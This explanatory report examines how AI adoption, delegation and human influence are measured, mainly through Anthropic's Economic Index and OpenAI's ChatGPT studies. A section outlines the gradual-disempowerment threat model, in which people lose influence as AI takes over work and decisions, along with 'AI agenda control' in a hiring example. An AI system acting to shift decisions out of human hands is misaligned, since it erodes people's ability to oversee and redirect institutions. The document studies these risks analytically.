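# What existing data show about AI adoption and the delegation of tasks to AI

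## Adoption, delegation and influence: three things that can be measured

Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies behind the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT, publish analyses of their users' conversations. The US Census Bureau and Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, ask businesses whether they use AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and Stanford University, in its yearly AI Index, compile figures produced by others. These sources bear on at least three different quantities, including adoption, delegation and influence, so their figures can't all be read as measures of the spread of AI.

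*Adoption* means that a person or firm uses AI at all in a stated period, and is usually measured as a share of people or firms. *Delegation* means handing a task or decision to an AI system, which carries it out with little or no human involvement. *Human influence* is people's power to decide, overrule or redirect what an institution does.

Adoption is the easiest to measure because it requires only a yes-or-no answer, which is also why it carries little information. A firm that has asked a chatbot one question and a firm that runs all its customer service on AI both count as adopters.

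Delegation comes in degrees, which a simple count of delegated tasks doesn't capture. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task on the user's behalf. Agents are AI systems that work through many steps with tools such as files, browsers or code. Users often give them vague instructions, so the agent also decides much of how to do the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, includes the transfer of responsibility and accountability in delegation. It also distinguishes between how much autonomy the agent has, how closely anyone monitors it, and whether anyone can undo the effects.

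### Three invented cases

Staff at a ten-person accountancy practice might use a chatbot to look up tax rules but write every letter and check every return themselves. A business survey would correctly count the practice as an AI user, although nobody there has delegated any tasks to AI. If the staff asked the chatbot twice as many questions next year, the practice would still be an AI user that had delegated nothing.

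A shopkeeper who lets an AI agent reorder stock through her account with a wholesaler, and stops looking at the orders, has delegated the task fairly completely. She can still withdraw the permission at any time and do the ordering herself. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which concerns people who use their online accounts through AI agents, defines delegation so that the account holder must be able to end the agent's access and the agent may do only what the account holder could already do. Ending access does not reverse what the agent has already done, such as placing an order that has since been delivered, although the shopkeeper can still delete a draft order.

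Whether she keeps her influence over the shop depends on whether she still knows the suppliers and the prices, which permission settings don't record. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change objectives and rules, and that formal authority could outlast effective influence if there were no longer a realistic way to restore that influence. A high rate of delegation is therefore weak evidence of lost influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots in practice, similarly treats deference to AI as neither a sign of disempowerment nor a problem in itself.

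Suppose a hospital receives 400 applications for a post. An AI system picks five applicants, and a panel of three people interviews them and votes. The minutes show a human decision from start to finish, although no person saw the other 395 applications. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organisation RAND, call this "AI agenda control", meaning that AI shapes which alternatives reach the people who decide. They list it separately from a fall in the number of people in decision-making roles and from AI systems gaining decision-making power of their own. The panel delegated the shortlisting, which would appear in the AI company's records as one small clerical task. The records would look much the same if the panel had read all 400 applications and used the AI's ranking only as a check, so the size of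 a delegated task is a very poor guide to how much influence the AI had.

### Why anyone would want to measure influence

In January 2025, Jan Kulveit and co-authors set out the hypothesis of *gradual disempowerment*, that people could lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in work, government and culture, without any sudden takeover. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests fairly well partly because they could not run without people. People influence these systems explicitly by voting and choosing what to buy, but also implicitly because their labour is needed. Once machines do the work, that need disappears, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to give its citizens a say. *Gradual disempowerment*, a summary by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes an early stage that looks like success, since the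 first firms and politicians to rely on AI do well and their competitors follow. Losses of influence in one domain then lead to losses in others. *Position*, the version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, gives the example of companies that use new economic power to influence policy and public opinion, and so gain more economic power. None of this requires an AI system to scheme. The predicted end is a permanent loss of human influence, and possibly extinction.

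The most serious published doubt concerns who would lose power. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, grants that wages may vanish but argues that the income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. It also argues that if the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies have aligned AI systems, meaning systems that pursue what those people want, they will have truthful advisers to warn them and will be few enough to coordinate. The likelier result is then an extreme concentration of power in a few human hands. The essay guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite a solution to the technical problem of alignment are about ten times less likely than such a concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It also doubts that handing decisions to AI is bad, since competent and well-aligned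 systems could increase people's effective control over their situation.

In a discussion thread, *Also very rough response*, one of Kulveit's co-authors answers that elites may well fail to coordinate, because some will accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a century and their AI can do anything afterwards. Each such bargain puts pressure on the rest. The co-author concedes that truthful advisers might prevent this, but adds that political leaders regularly appoint bad advisers or listen to them. After this exchange, the point about ownership seems stronger than the point about coordination. The disagreement matters less for measurement than it might, because both sides expect most people to lose influence and differ only about the last few. But to capture the outcome the doubter thinks most likely, a statistic would have to record which humans made a decision, not only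 whether a human or a machine made it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in Kulveit's scenario only ever reinforces the drift towards catastrophe, and that sociologists would not recognise a society that offered no meaningful opposition to it. If he is right, the data should include tasks that people take back and systems that they refuse, as well as tasks they hand over. Neither side can yet cite an agreed data series. Moon and Boudreaux state that no widely accepted metrics exist for the erosion of human decision-making, though they and others have proposed some.

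### Surveys, usage logs and collections

Surveys ask people or firms what they do. A well-drawn sample includes those who never use AI, so the results can represent a whole country. Errors typically come from inaccurate answers. A finance director answering for her company may not know that half the sales team uses a chatbot, and another may count a spam filter as AI. Firms that do not respond may also differ from those that do. A larger sample reduces the error due to chance but not these other errors.

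A usage log is a developer's own record of what users asked its AI system and what the system did, so it does not depend on users' memory or self-image. The typical error is to generalise from one company's customers, or from the portion of them that the company chose to study. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool that Anthropic built to analyse conversations with Claude. The sample of a million conversations came from the free and Pro versions of the chatbot. It left out business subscriptions and the API, through which a company's own software calls an AI model without a chat window, and where one would expect a good deal of delegation. The mix of uses also depends on whose conversations are collected. Tamkin and colleagues examined two public collections of chats and found that coding was common in both, but one had many requests for image-generation prompts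 and the other had more attempts to test what the models could do.

A log also omits what the user does after the conversation ends. A user may send the drafted letter unread, rewrite it or throw it away, and the developer sees the same record in each case. The developer decides what to publish, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition gives AI companies a reason to keep usage data private.

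Compilations bring together figures from other organizations and collect no new data. They are useful for comparing countries and years, but they repeat every error in their sources and add another by comparing figures that were measured differently. For example, one country's statistics office might ask firms with ten or more employees about the past year, while another's asks firms of every size about the past two weeks. Part of the difference between the two countries' figures would then come from the questionnaires.

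### How a machine sorts a million conversations

Usage logs are too large for people to read in full, and few users would want strangers reading their private conversations. Developers therefore use a *classifier*, here a language model told to sort conversations into categories. In Clio, a model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries with similar numbers. A model gives each group a title, and the system arranges the groups into a hierarchy, from broad headings such as writing assistance to narrower ones. The system removes groups that contain conversations from too few separate accounts. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

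To test the result, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they knew in advance. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. But an artificial chat written around one topic is probably easier to sort than a real one that moves between topics, and judging whether a user handed a task over or stayed involved is harder than identifying the task.

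Clio derives its categories from the conversations themselves. To connect conversations with jobs, researchers need a fixed list, and much of this research uses O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. It covers 923 occupations and contains more than 19,000 task statements. A classifier matches each conversation to the task statement that fits it best, and researchers can then identify which occupations' tasks appear in the conversations.

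In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of software tools that agents can call, the list of 18,796 task descriptions was too long to fit into the model's input at once. The study therefore arranged the tasks in a tree. The model picks a broad branch, then a cluster of 12 to 142 tasks, then a single task. If it picks the wrong branch, the item is placed in the wrong part of the economy, and the later choices can't correct the error.

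Many O\*NET entries also combine several activities, and *Where can AI be used?* (Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is often hard to tell which one is relevant. If an entry covers inspecting a machine, repairing it and writing up the repair, a user who wants help only with the write-up may appear to have used AI for all three. *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025) adds that O\*NET was never meant to track change over time. New releases come out every quarter, but the latest data for some occupations were collected in 2006.

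*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) includes the instruction given to its classifier, a model that receives a brief summary of a chat and three candidate tasks. The instruction is to be inclusive, keeping any task that shares the core skill and rejecting only those with no conceivable connection. A chat about an equilibrium constant in chemistry therefore matches a task about calculating amounts of chemicals. This choice is defensible, but a stricter instruction would have produced fewer matches from the same chats.

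Even an accurate classifier can understate a trend. Suppose users delegate in 30% of conversations, and the classifier is right 90% of the time on both delegated and non-delegated conversations. In every 100 conversations, it correctly identifies 27 of the 30 delegated ones and wrongly adds 7 of the other 70, so the published figure is 34%. If true delegation rises to 40% the next year, the published figure rises to 42% (36 plus 6). The measured increase is eight points instead of ten, even though the classifier's error rate is the same for both kinds of conversation. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns of this kind of weakened relationship, and separately of systematic error, where a model consistently misclassifies certain topics or styles.

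Human readers would not settle every case. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with three human coders across several studies and found that the models tended to disagree on the same texts as the humans. Some of what looks like machine error comes from unclear boundaries between categories, and the boundary between handing over a task and working through it with the AI is likely to be unclear too.

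### Counting firms and counting jobs

Business survey results also depend on whether firms are weighted by the number of people they employ, and this choice can change the headline figure more than any of the errors above. Suppose an economy has 100 firms and 1,000 workers, with 5 workers at each of 99 firms and 505 at the other. If only the large firm uses AI, adoption is 1% when every firm counts equally. The *employment-weighted share*, which counts each firm in proportion to its workforce, is 505 in 1,000, or 50.5%.

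| Firms that use AI | Share of firms | Employment-weighted share |
|---|---|---|
| The large firm only | 1% | 50.5% |
| The large firm and ten small ones | 11% | 55.5% |
| All the small firms, but not the large one | 99% | 49.5% |

Both columns are correct. The share of firms measures how common AI is among businesses, and small businesses dominate it because there are so many of them. The employment-weighted share measures the proportion of workers whose firms use AI. It does not measure how many people use AI themselves, since all 505 employees of the large firm count towards it even if only a dozen have ever used a chatbot. In that case, a survey of workers in the same economy would report 1.2%.

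## The Anthropic Economic Index

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports, begun in February 2025, based on Anthropic's own usage logs. It gives more direct evidence about delegation than adoption rates do, because Anthropic has recorded from the start both what tasks people use Claude for and how they divide the work with it. However, Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and most of the figures rest on Claude's judgments about users' conversations with it.

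### From a conversation to a percentage

Anthropic bases each report on a random sample. For the January 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) drew a million conversations from the free, Pro and Max versions of its chat service, Claude.ai, and a million records from its API, all from one week in November 2025. Anthropic reports the two samples separately because the chat sample mostly represents consumers and the API sample mostly represents businesses.

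Each record in the chat sample is a whole conversation, while each record in the API sample is a single prompt and its response, because the data don't link one API request to the next. Suppose a law firm's software asks Claude to summarise a contract, then asks for a shorter version, then asks for a corrected date. Anthropic has three separate records, and each could easily be mistaken for a complete task delegated in a single request. This probably explains some of the gap between API and chat in the figures below.

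Much as in Clio, Claude then matches each conversation in the sample to an O\*NET task, so that researchers see only totals. Anthropic ignores any task with fewer than 15 matches. More than 3,000 tasks appeared in the chat sample of November 2025, but ten of them made up 24% of conversations, and one, correcting errors in software, made up 6%.

In its March 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) stated that in about 49% of jobs, at least a quarter of the tasks had been performed using Claude. A task counts once enough conversations match it, whoever held them, so a student's bookkeeping exercise can count towards an accountant's job. The figure is also cumulative across reports, so it can rise but not fall. Because it measures how many kinds of task people have tried with Claude, it does not show that AI does a quarter of the work in half of all jobs.

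Claude assigns each conversation to one of five patterns of interaction. Anthropic groups these patterns into *automation*, where the user hands over a task with little further input, and *augmentation*, where the user works through the task with the AI.

| Pattern | What the user does | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Gives Claude a task, with minimal back-and-forth | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and gives feedback as needed | Automation |
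| Task iteration | Works through a task jointly with Claude | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks for feedback on their own work | Augmentation |

The automation share is the percentage of conversations that fit the directive or feedback loop pattern. In November 2025, 3% of conversations fit none of the five patterns.

The measured split between automation and augmentation depends a good deal on how conversations are sorted into feedback loops, which count as automation, and task iteration, which counts as augmentation. When a user asks for an email, then a friendlier tone, then a shorter version, reasonable readers could disagree about whether the user automated the email and corrected it or wrote it jointly with Claude.

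The learning pattern creates a different difficulty for measuring influence, because Anthropic's classes describe how the user and Claude produce an output and are a weak guide to who made a decision. If a woman asks Claude which of two pension plans suits her and takes the answer, the conversation would probably count as learning, and therefore as augmentation. A tourist's request to translate a menu would count as automation, even though the woman has handed over a far more important decision.

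### The automation share, 2025 to 2026

In chat, the share rose during 2025 and then fell part of the way back. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that directive conversations grew from 27% to 39% of the total in about eight months, and that automation exceeded augmentation for the first time. They suggested that models might have become good enough to get a task right at the first attempt, or that users might have learned to trust them with whole tasks. They argued that better models would put the people who do those tasks at greater risk of displacement, whereas if users had learned to delegate, workers who adapt quickly would benefit. They also noted that the user base might have changed.

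| Data collected | Report | Automation in chat | Directive only, in chat | Automation in the API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | February 2025 | 41% | 27% | Not studied |
| August 2025 | September 2025 | 49% | 39% | 77% |
| November 2025 | January 2026 | 45% | 32% | About 75% |
| February 2026 | March 2026 | Augmentation up slightly | No figure in the text | Down sharply |

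By November, augmentation was again more common than automation in chat, at 52%. Anthropic suggested that new product features, such as memory across conversations, might have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. It still saw an underlying trend towards automation, but thought the August spike overstated its pace.

The drop in automation from 49% to 45%, which put augmentation back in front, may be an artifact of the classifier. Anthropic classifies conversations with its current models, so the classifier changes between reports. Appel and colleagues found that Sonnet 4 put automation at 49% for the August conversations, while the older Sonnet 3.7 put it at 45% for the same conversations. For November, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5. The seven-point fall in directive conversations is harder to attribute to the classifier, although a rise of about three points in feedback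 loops, which are also automation, offset part of it. The rise in automation over the first eight months seems more reliable, because the older classifier also found a rise, though a smaller one.

The API figures are higher throughout, as one would expect when software rather than a person sends the request. Anthropic named sales outreach (including drafting cold emails) and automated trading (including proposing specific investments) as two uses whose share of API traffic had at least doubled in the three months to February 2026. Both are plausible cases of delegation in the full sense, since a company may run them without anyone reading each response.

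Yet in the same report Anthropic found that automation had fallen sharply across the API as a whole. It gave no reason, but Claude Code, its programming agent, had grown to a large share of the API sample. Claude Code splits a job into many smaller calls that Anthropic labels as separate tasks, so the fall may have more to do with how agents divide up their work than with any change in what people delegate.

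The chat series is also hard to interpret on its own because people move tasks between products. Anthropic reports that coding tasks have been moving out of chat and into more automated workflows in the API. Suppose people bring 100 tasks to chat and hand over 45 of them. The next year they move 20 of those tasks to an agent, including 9 that they had been handing over. They still hand over 36 of the 80 tasks left in chat, so the automation share in chat is still 45%. But if they now hand over all 20 of the tasks they moved to the agent, they delegate 56 of the 100 tasks, up from 45 the year before.

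In the February 2026 data, people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were more likely to iterate with it and less likely to give it a bare instruction, by 8.7 percentage points according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Anthropic had guessed in 2025 that skilled users would automate more. The comparison can't show that individuals delegate less as they learn, because early adopters were a more technical group and the data omit everyone who tried Claude and gave up. But it is evidence against the idea that people start cautiously and delegate more each month.

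### Use by country

Appel and colleagues introduced a usage index to compare countries of different sizes:

*usage index = the country's share of Claude use ÷ the country's share of the working-age population*

Each country's value is its share of Claude conversations divided by its share of the working-age population (ages 15 to 64). A value of 1 means that a country uses Claude exactly as much as expected from its working-age population. Singapore accounted for about 5,400 of the conversations in the August 2025 sample, or roughly 0.56% of those assigned to a country, and for about 0.12% of the working-age population in the calculation. This gives its published value of 4.57, usually rounded to 4.6. Israel had the highest value, at 7.0. The United States had 3.62, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.20.

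Income accounts for much of the difference between countries. A country with 1% more output per person of working age had about 0.7% more Claude use per person. However, because the index is built from shares, it measures a country's position relative to others, not its growth. If every country doubled its use, every value would stay the same. The index also counts conversations rather than people, and it covers only Claude. A few thousand programmers who use Claude all day could raise a small country's value, and a country whose residents prefer ChatGPT would rank low however much they used it.

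Appel and colleagues found that, across countries, higher adoption went with less delegation. After adjusting for differences in the tasks people bring, they found that users in low-use countries handed over complete tasks more often, while users in high-use countries worked more collaboratively.

Estimating trends in the index reliably takes more than a few months of data. In January 2026 Anthropic estimated that US states would reach equal use per person in two to five years if the latest changes continued. With three more months of data, it revised the estimate to between five and nine years.

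### The five primitives

The automation share gives a one-line translation the same weight as an afternoon of software design. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic added five measures, which it calls "primitives", meaning simple building blocks for later analysis. Claude produces them by answering a fixed set of questions about each transcript.

*Task complexity* covers how long the task would take a person with and without AI, and whether the conversation contains several tasks. The average chat task would have taken a professional 3.1 hours without AI and took about 15 minutes with Claude. *Skills* covers the years of education needed to understand the prompt and the response, and whether the user could have done the task unaided. *Use case* separates work (46% of chats in November 2025), personal use (35%) and coursework (19%). *AI autonomy* is a score from 1 to 5 for how much of the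 decision-making the user leaves to Claude. *Task success* is whether Claude judged that it had completed the task, which was the case for 67% of chats and 49% of API records.

Nobody timed these users or tested their work. Anthropic checked the chat classifiers against a human researcher's ratings of a small set of transcripts whose users had sent in feedback, and the API classifiers against internal and artificial data. It discarded the classifiers that did badly and claims only "directional accuracy" for the rest, meaning that higher scores should indicate more of the thing measured. It warns against taking any of the scores as exact. That standard is adequate for ranking tasks, but less so for calculations that use the scores themselves, such as Anthropic's productivity forecast. When Anthropic multiplied its estimated time savings by Claude's success rates, as judged by Claude, the predicted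 gain in US labour productivity fell from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 on the chat data and 1.0 on the API data.

Autonomy is the important addition for studying delegation. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to translate a paragraph into French. The conversation counts as automation because the user hands over the whole task, but its autonomy score is low because Claude has little to decide. If a user planned their week with Claude and discussed each day, the conversation would count as augmentation, but its autonomy score could be high because Claude might still make most of the choices.

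Measures of automation and autonomy can rank the same products in opposite orders. In November 2025, about three quarters of API records counted as automation, compared with less than half of chats, but chat users gave Claude more autonomy on average. Businesses were apparently handing over many narrow, well-specified jobs, while people in chat stayed involved but specified less. Between November and February, autonomy in chat rose again even as augmentation edged up. Judging by the automation share alone, people were keeping slightly more of the work for themselves, but they were also leaving more of the choices to Claude.

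### Autonomy in the June 2026 report

The June 2026 report appears to be the latest, as the Index's web page still listed 26 June as its last update in mid-November. Anthropic's economists have since published separate studies, including one on how researchers use Claude. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*, the study covered 207,049 sessions and found that data analysis was the main use, although the scientists surveyed thought that coming up with ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results.

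By June, Anthropic had concluded that chat transcripts no longer captured how people used Claude, because more sessions were long tasks carried out by agents. It now compared Claude Code with a combined group of chat and Cowork, its agent for general office work. The main text gives no overall automation share that would directly continue the series in the table above.

Anthropic also now samples some conversations every day, whereas each earlier report relied on a single week of data. A single week can be misleading because usage varies with the calendar. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. In the March report, Anthropic had already attributed part of a fall in coursework, from 19% to 12%, to school holidays.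 Daily data should eventually make it possible to separate seasonal changes from real trends in delegation.

A new classifier sorts conversations into more than 30 categories by the main thing Claude produced. In chat and Cowork, explanations were the most common output (17% of conversations), followed by documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). With the classifier, Anthropic could compare autonomy between products for the same kind of output. Calculations and translations scored lowest on autonomy, while apps, games and presentations, which involve many possible choices, scored among the highest.

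Autonomy was higher in Claude Code for 26 of the 31 kinds of output that Anthropic compared. The average gap was 0.37 points on the five-point scale. About a third of the gap came from differences in what people made, such as the use of Claude Code to build apps, which leave a lot to Claude in any product. The other two thirds, roughly 0.25 points, came from people leaving more to Claude when they made the same things.

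People work differently in chat and Cowork than in Claude Code. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article contained 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt.

Anthropic checked whether better models explained the difference, since 54% of Claude Code sessions ran on Opus, its most capable class of model at the time, compared with 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. Among conversations that used the mid-range Sonnet models, a gap of 0.26 points remained. Anthropic concluded that the product probably matters more than the model. That is reasonable, but users were not randomly assigned to products. People who already want to delegate a task such as writing a blog post may choose Claude Code for that reason, in which case the gap would reflect who chooses the product more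 than the product's effect on them.

The size of the gap is also hard to interpret. A difference of 0.37 points on a scale from "none" to "extreme" has no plain meaning, as a percentage would, and the step from 1 to 2 need not represent the same amount of delegation as the step from 4 to 5. The number of prompts is more concrete, but a single four-page prompt that settles the argument, the examples and the tone could leave Claude less freedom than 13 rounds that began with "write something about our new office". The data are therefore fairly strong evidence that people delegate more in Claude Code, but weak evidence of how much more.

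Anthropic divided work conversations into three groups by the typical wage of the matching occupation. In the highest-wage group, Claude produced 1.34 times as much text per turn as in the lowest-wage group, but users also took 1.53 times as many turns, which suggests they stayed involved in the work. Anthropic reads this as a sign that AI is supporting well-paid workers more than displacing them, though some of the extra turns may be users asking again for something Claude got wrong.

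### What heavy delegators expect

Anthropic launched a regular survey of Claude users in April 2026. For the June report, it linked the answers to respondents' usage from mid-May to early June, which makes it possible to compare what people think about AI with what they did with it. Anthropic sampled up to 20 sessions per person and calculated the share that were automated. It excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions, which left about 9,700 people.

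The survey asked what effect people expected AI to have over the next year on six aspects of their work: pay, job security, the ability to find a new job, meaning, autonomy and human contact. People who automated more were more optimistic about all six, and the relationship was strongest for pay and finding a new job. Overall, 57% of respondents reported that AI had made their skills more valuable, and people who automated more were more likely to report this.

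These answers run against the common worry that people who delegate the most to AI will feel the most replaceable. But they may equally reflect who chooses to delegate, since people enthusiastic about AI tend both to hand it whole tasks and to expect good things from it. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't rule this out. It adjusted for how long people had used Claude, assuming that enthusiasts sign up early, and the result hardly changed. However, length of use is a rough measure of enthusiasm, and by 2026 many enthusiasts must have been new customers.

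In the survey, 68% of respondents said they learned more with AI, and heavy delegators reported this at about the same rate as everyone else. Anthropic cautions that these are self-assessments and that skills can erode even while people report learning more. This caveat deserves more weight than the finding, because a translator who now checks Claude's drafts may have learned a lot about AI and still translate more slowly unaided than she did two years ago. Repeated tests of unaided work would detect a loss of skill that a questionnaire would probably miss.

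The respondents also differed from the US workforce. About 30% worked in computing and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US workers, and 23% were managers, compared with 7%. Only 12% were women. Women's automation share was 7.3 points lower than that of men in similar occupations. If women had made up half the sample and that gap had held, the average automation share would have been almost three points lower.

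Answers about AI depend heavily on who is asked. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked US workers and Anthropic's staff similar questions. Only 5% of US workers thought AI could do at least four fifths of their current job by 2030, compared with over half of Anthropic's staff. In the Index survey, more than a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. The questions differ, but active Claude users evidently resemble Anthropic's staff more than they resemble the workforce, and people whose employers impose AI on them may not share their optimism about delegation.

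### How far the measure can be trusted

The Index covers only some of one developer's users. Its 2025 chat samples, like Clio's, left out business subscriptions, and its API samples exclude traffic that reaches Claude through other companies. OpenAI sorts its ChatGPT data into its own categories, so the two companies' figures can't simply be combined into a market total. The automation share can also change when Claude's mix of customers changes, even if no individual uses it differently. In early 2026, for example, a wave of sign-ups brought more casual users, who asked about sport and the weather.

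Claude also grades its own conversations. This protects privacy, and a human reader might not do better on the difficult cases, but it can inflate the success score. If Claude applies a tax rule incorrectly in an answer, it is likely to repeat the error when it grades that answer, and the mistake is then counted as a success. A classifier from another company would tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic publishes its aggregate data, and in 2026 it ran a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude usage. Both help outsiders question the conclusions, but to check the grades they would need access to a representative set of transcripts, which few users would welcome.

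All usage logs end with the conversation, and this is the hardest limitation to remove. If a manager asks Claude for a memo in one prompt and then spends the afternoon rewriting it by hand, her conversation counts as automation. If a colleague goes through a dozen rounds with Claude on his own memo and then sends it to the board without checking the figures, his conversation counts as augmentation. Measured by the automation share, she delegated more, even though she kept control of the final text and he did not. The error can run in either direction, so raising or lowering every figure would not correct it.

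Some evidence about what happens after people delegate work to AI comes from inside Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents' work. Few firms use AI this heavily, and Anthropic's staff are not typical office workers, but any firm whose agents write faster than its staff can read would have the same problem. In studies separate from the Index, Anthropic has also examined how users oversee agents and how conversations can disempower users.

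## OpenAI's studies of ChatGPT and Codex, and what other developers publish

ChatGPT has far more users than Claude, and they are a more general group, so OpenAI's data come closer to describing the typical chatbot user. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports 700 million weekly users in July 2025, about a tenth of the world's adults, though someone with two accounts counts twice. OpenAI has no category that matches Anthropic's automation share. Its 2026 data on Codex, an agent that began as a programming tool and now does other office work, are more relevant to delegation. But they measure delegation largely by the number of output tokens, the pieces of text that a model generates, which is a poor measure of it.

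### What a million ChatGPT messages contain

Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and drew one message from each. After software removed personal details, a small OpenAI model, gpt-5-mini, classified each message. The researchers also gave the model up to ten earlier messages, because a request like "10 more" is unclear without context. None of the researchers read any messages.

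The sample covers only consumer accounts (Free, Plus and Pro) and leaves out the Business, Enterprise and Education plans. It also leaves out people under 18, people who had not logged in, deleted conversations, and anyone who had opted out of letting OpenAI train its models on their messages. These exclusions probably affect some groups of users more than others. A solicitor with confidential files is more likely than a student to opt out or to have an account through an employer, so the sample may well miss some of the highest-stakes work.

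Even so, 27% of messages in the sample were work-related in June 2025, down from 47% a year earlier. Work messages more than tripled over that year, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but other messages grew eightfold. Only 4.2% of messages were about computer programming, compared with about a third of work-related conversations in Anthropic's first study of Claude.

The classifier put each message into one of three categories, according to what the user wanted. *Asking* means seeking information or advice, *doing* means requesting that ChatGPT perform a task, and *expressing* covers messages that do neither, such as a remark about having had a good day.

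| Messages | Asking | Doing | Expressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, May 2024 to June 2025 | 49% | 40% | 11% |
| Work-related only | 35% | 56% | 9% |
| All, July 2024 | About 46% | About 46% | Just under 8% |
| All, late June 2025 | 51.6% | 34.6% | 13.8% |

OpenAI's "doing" category is broader than delegation. OpenAI's own examples include rewriting an email to make it more formal, where the user supplies the content and sees the result before anyone else does. In about two thirds of writing messages, users ask ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise rework text they provided. OpenAI also classifies single messages, while Anthropic classifies whole chat conversations. If a user goes through a dozen drafts with ChatGPT, OpenAI counts a dozen "doing" messages, whereas Anthropic would probably count the same conversation once, as augmentation.

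The number of doing messages grew even though their share fell from about 46% to 34.6%. Total messages rose from 451 million a day in June 2024 to 2,627 million a year later, so doing messages rose from roughly 210 million a day to roughly 910 million. The share of messages asking for technical help fell from 12% to about 5%, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved from ChatGPT to the API and to agents.

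Chatterji and colleagues checked the classifiers against human judgments on WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users had agreed to publication. They report that the classifiers' labels correlate highly with the human ones. WildChat is a reasonable test set, but people who know that strangers may read their chats probably write about different things than other users do. The categories also describe what a user intended, which nobody observes. The researchers acknowledge this and present the results as the best guesses a human reader would make.

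### Asking and deciding

Someone who asks an AI a question hasn't delegated anything, since they still have to act on the answer. Yet asking for advice may shape people's decisions more than having the AI do tasks, as with choosing a pension plan, which Anthropic would probably count as augmentation. A café owner might follow ChatGPT's advice to move to cheaper premises, then have it write the letter giving notice on her lease. She would have delegated only the letter, even though the advice had determined where her business would be.

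OpenAI's findings somewhat support this possibility. The classifier's instructions define asking partly by its purpose of helping the user make better decisions. When Chatterji and colleagues matched work messages to O\*NET's broad work activities, "making decisions and solving problems" was one of the two most common activities in every occupational group with enough data to rank two. Asking is also more common among people in well-paid technical jobs, making up 47% of work messages from people in computer-related occupations, compared with 32% from people in non-professional ones.

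Chatterji and colleagues argue that ChatGPT creates much of its economic value as an adviser, because better decisions raise output in knowledge-intensive jobs. They add that users seem happier with answers to asking messages than with the results of doing messages. But the satisfaction score is based on the user's next message, which is sent before most advice has proved right or wrong.

Many of the questions people ask ChatGPT have no bearing on any decision. OpenAI's examples include who was president after Lincoln, and Chatterji and colleagues describe the "seeking information" topic, 24% of messages by mid-2025, as a very close substitute for web search. Before chatbots, people consulted search engines, accountants and relatives, and they ignored much of what they heard. Advice can also increase a person's influence. For example, a tenant who learns that his landlord has no right to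 evict him can better resist pressure to leave.

The split between asking and doing is therefore a bad proxy for influence, which it can overstate or understate. A rise in asking could mean that people are better informed when they decide, or that they have begun to approve what ChatGPT suggests. Telling these apart would require knowing how much depended on the answer and whether the user would have chosen differently without it, which OpenAI's categories don't record.

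### OpenAI Signals

In February 2026 OpenAI turned the study into a regular data release called OpenAI Signals and promised quarterly updates (OpenAI, 2026). It has kept to that schedule so far. As of its 26 October update, the *Signals individual data* page (OpenAI, 2026) had data up to September 2026. Anyone may download the files, titled *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), and reuse them with attribution.

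The first edition consisted of 16 data files based on 100,000 consumer messages a month, going back to July 2024. The files break messages down by topic, whether they relate to work, users' age group, and whether users have typically masculine or feminine first names. The most useful file for studying delegation gives the monthly split between asking, doing and expressing, separately for work and other messages. Other files rank countries and US states by messages per person.

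OpenAI deliberately blurs the figures. It uses *differential privacy*, a technique that adds random noise so that nobody can work out from the published statistics whether they include a particular message. For a share that compares two groups with A and B messages, the calculation is:

*published share = (A + noise₁) ÷ (A + noise₁ + B + noise₂)*

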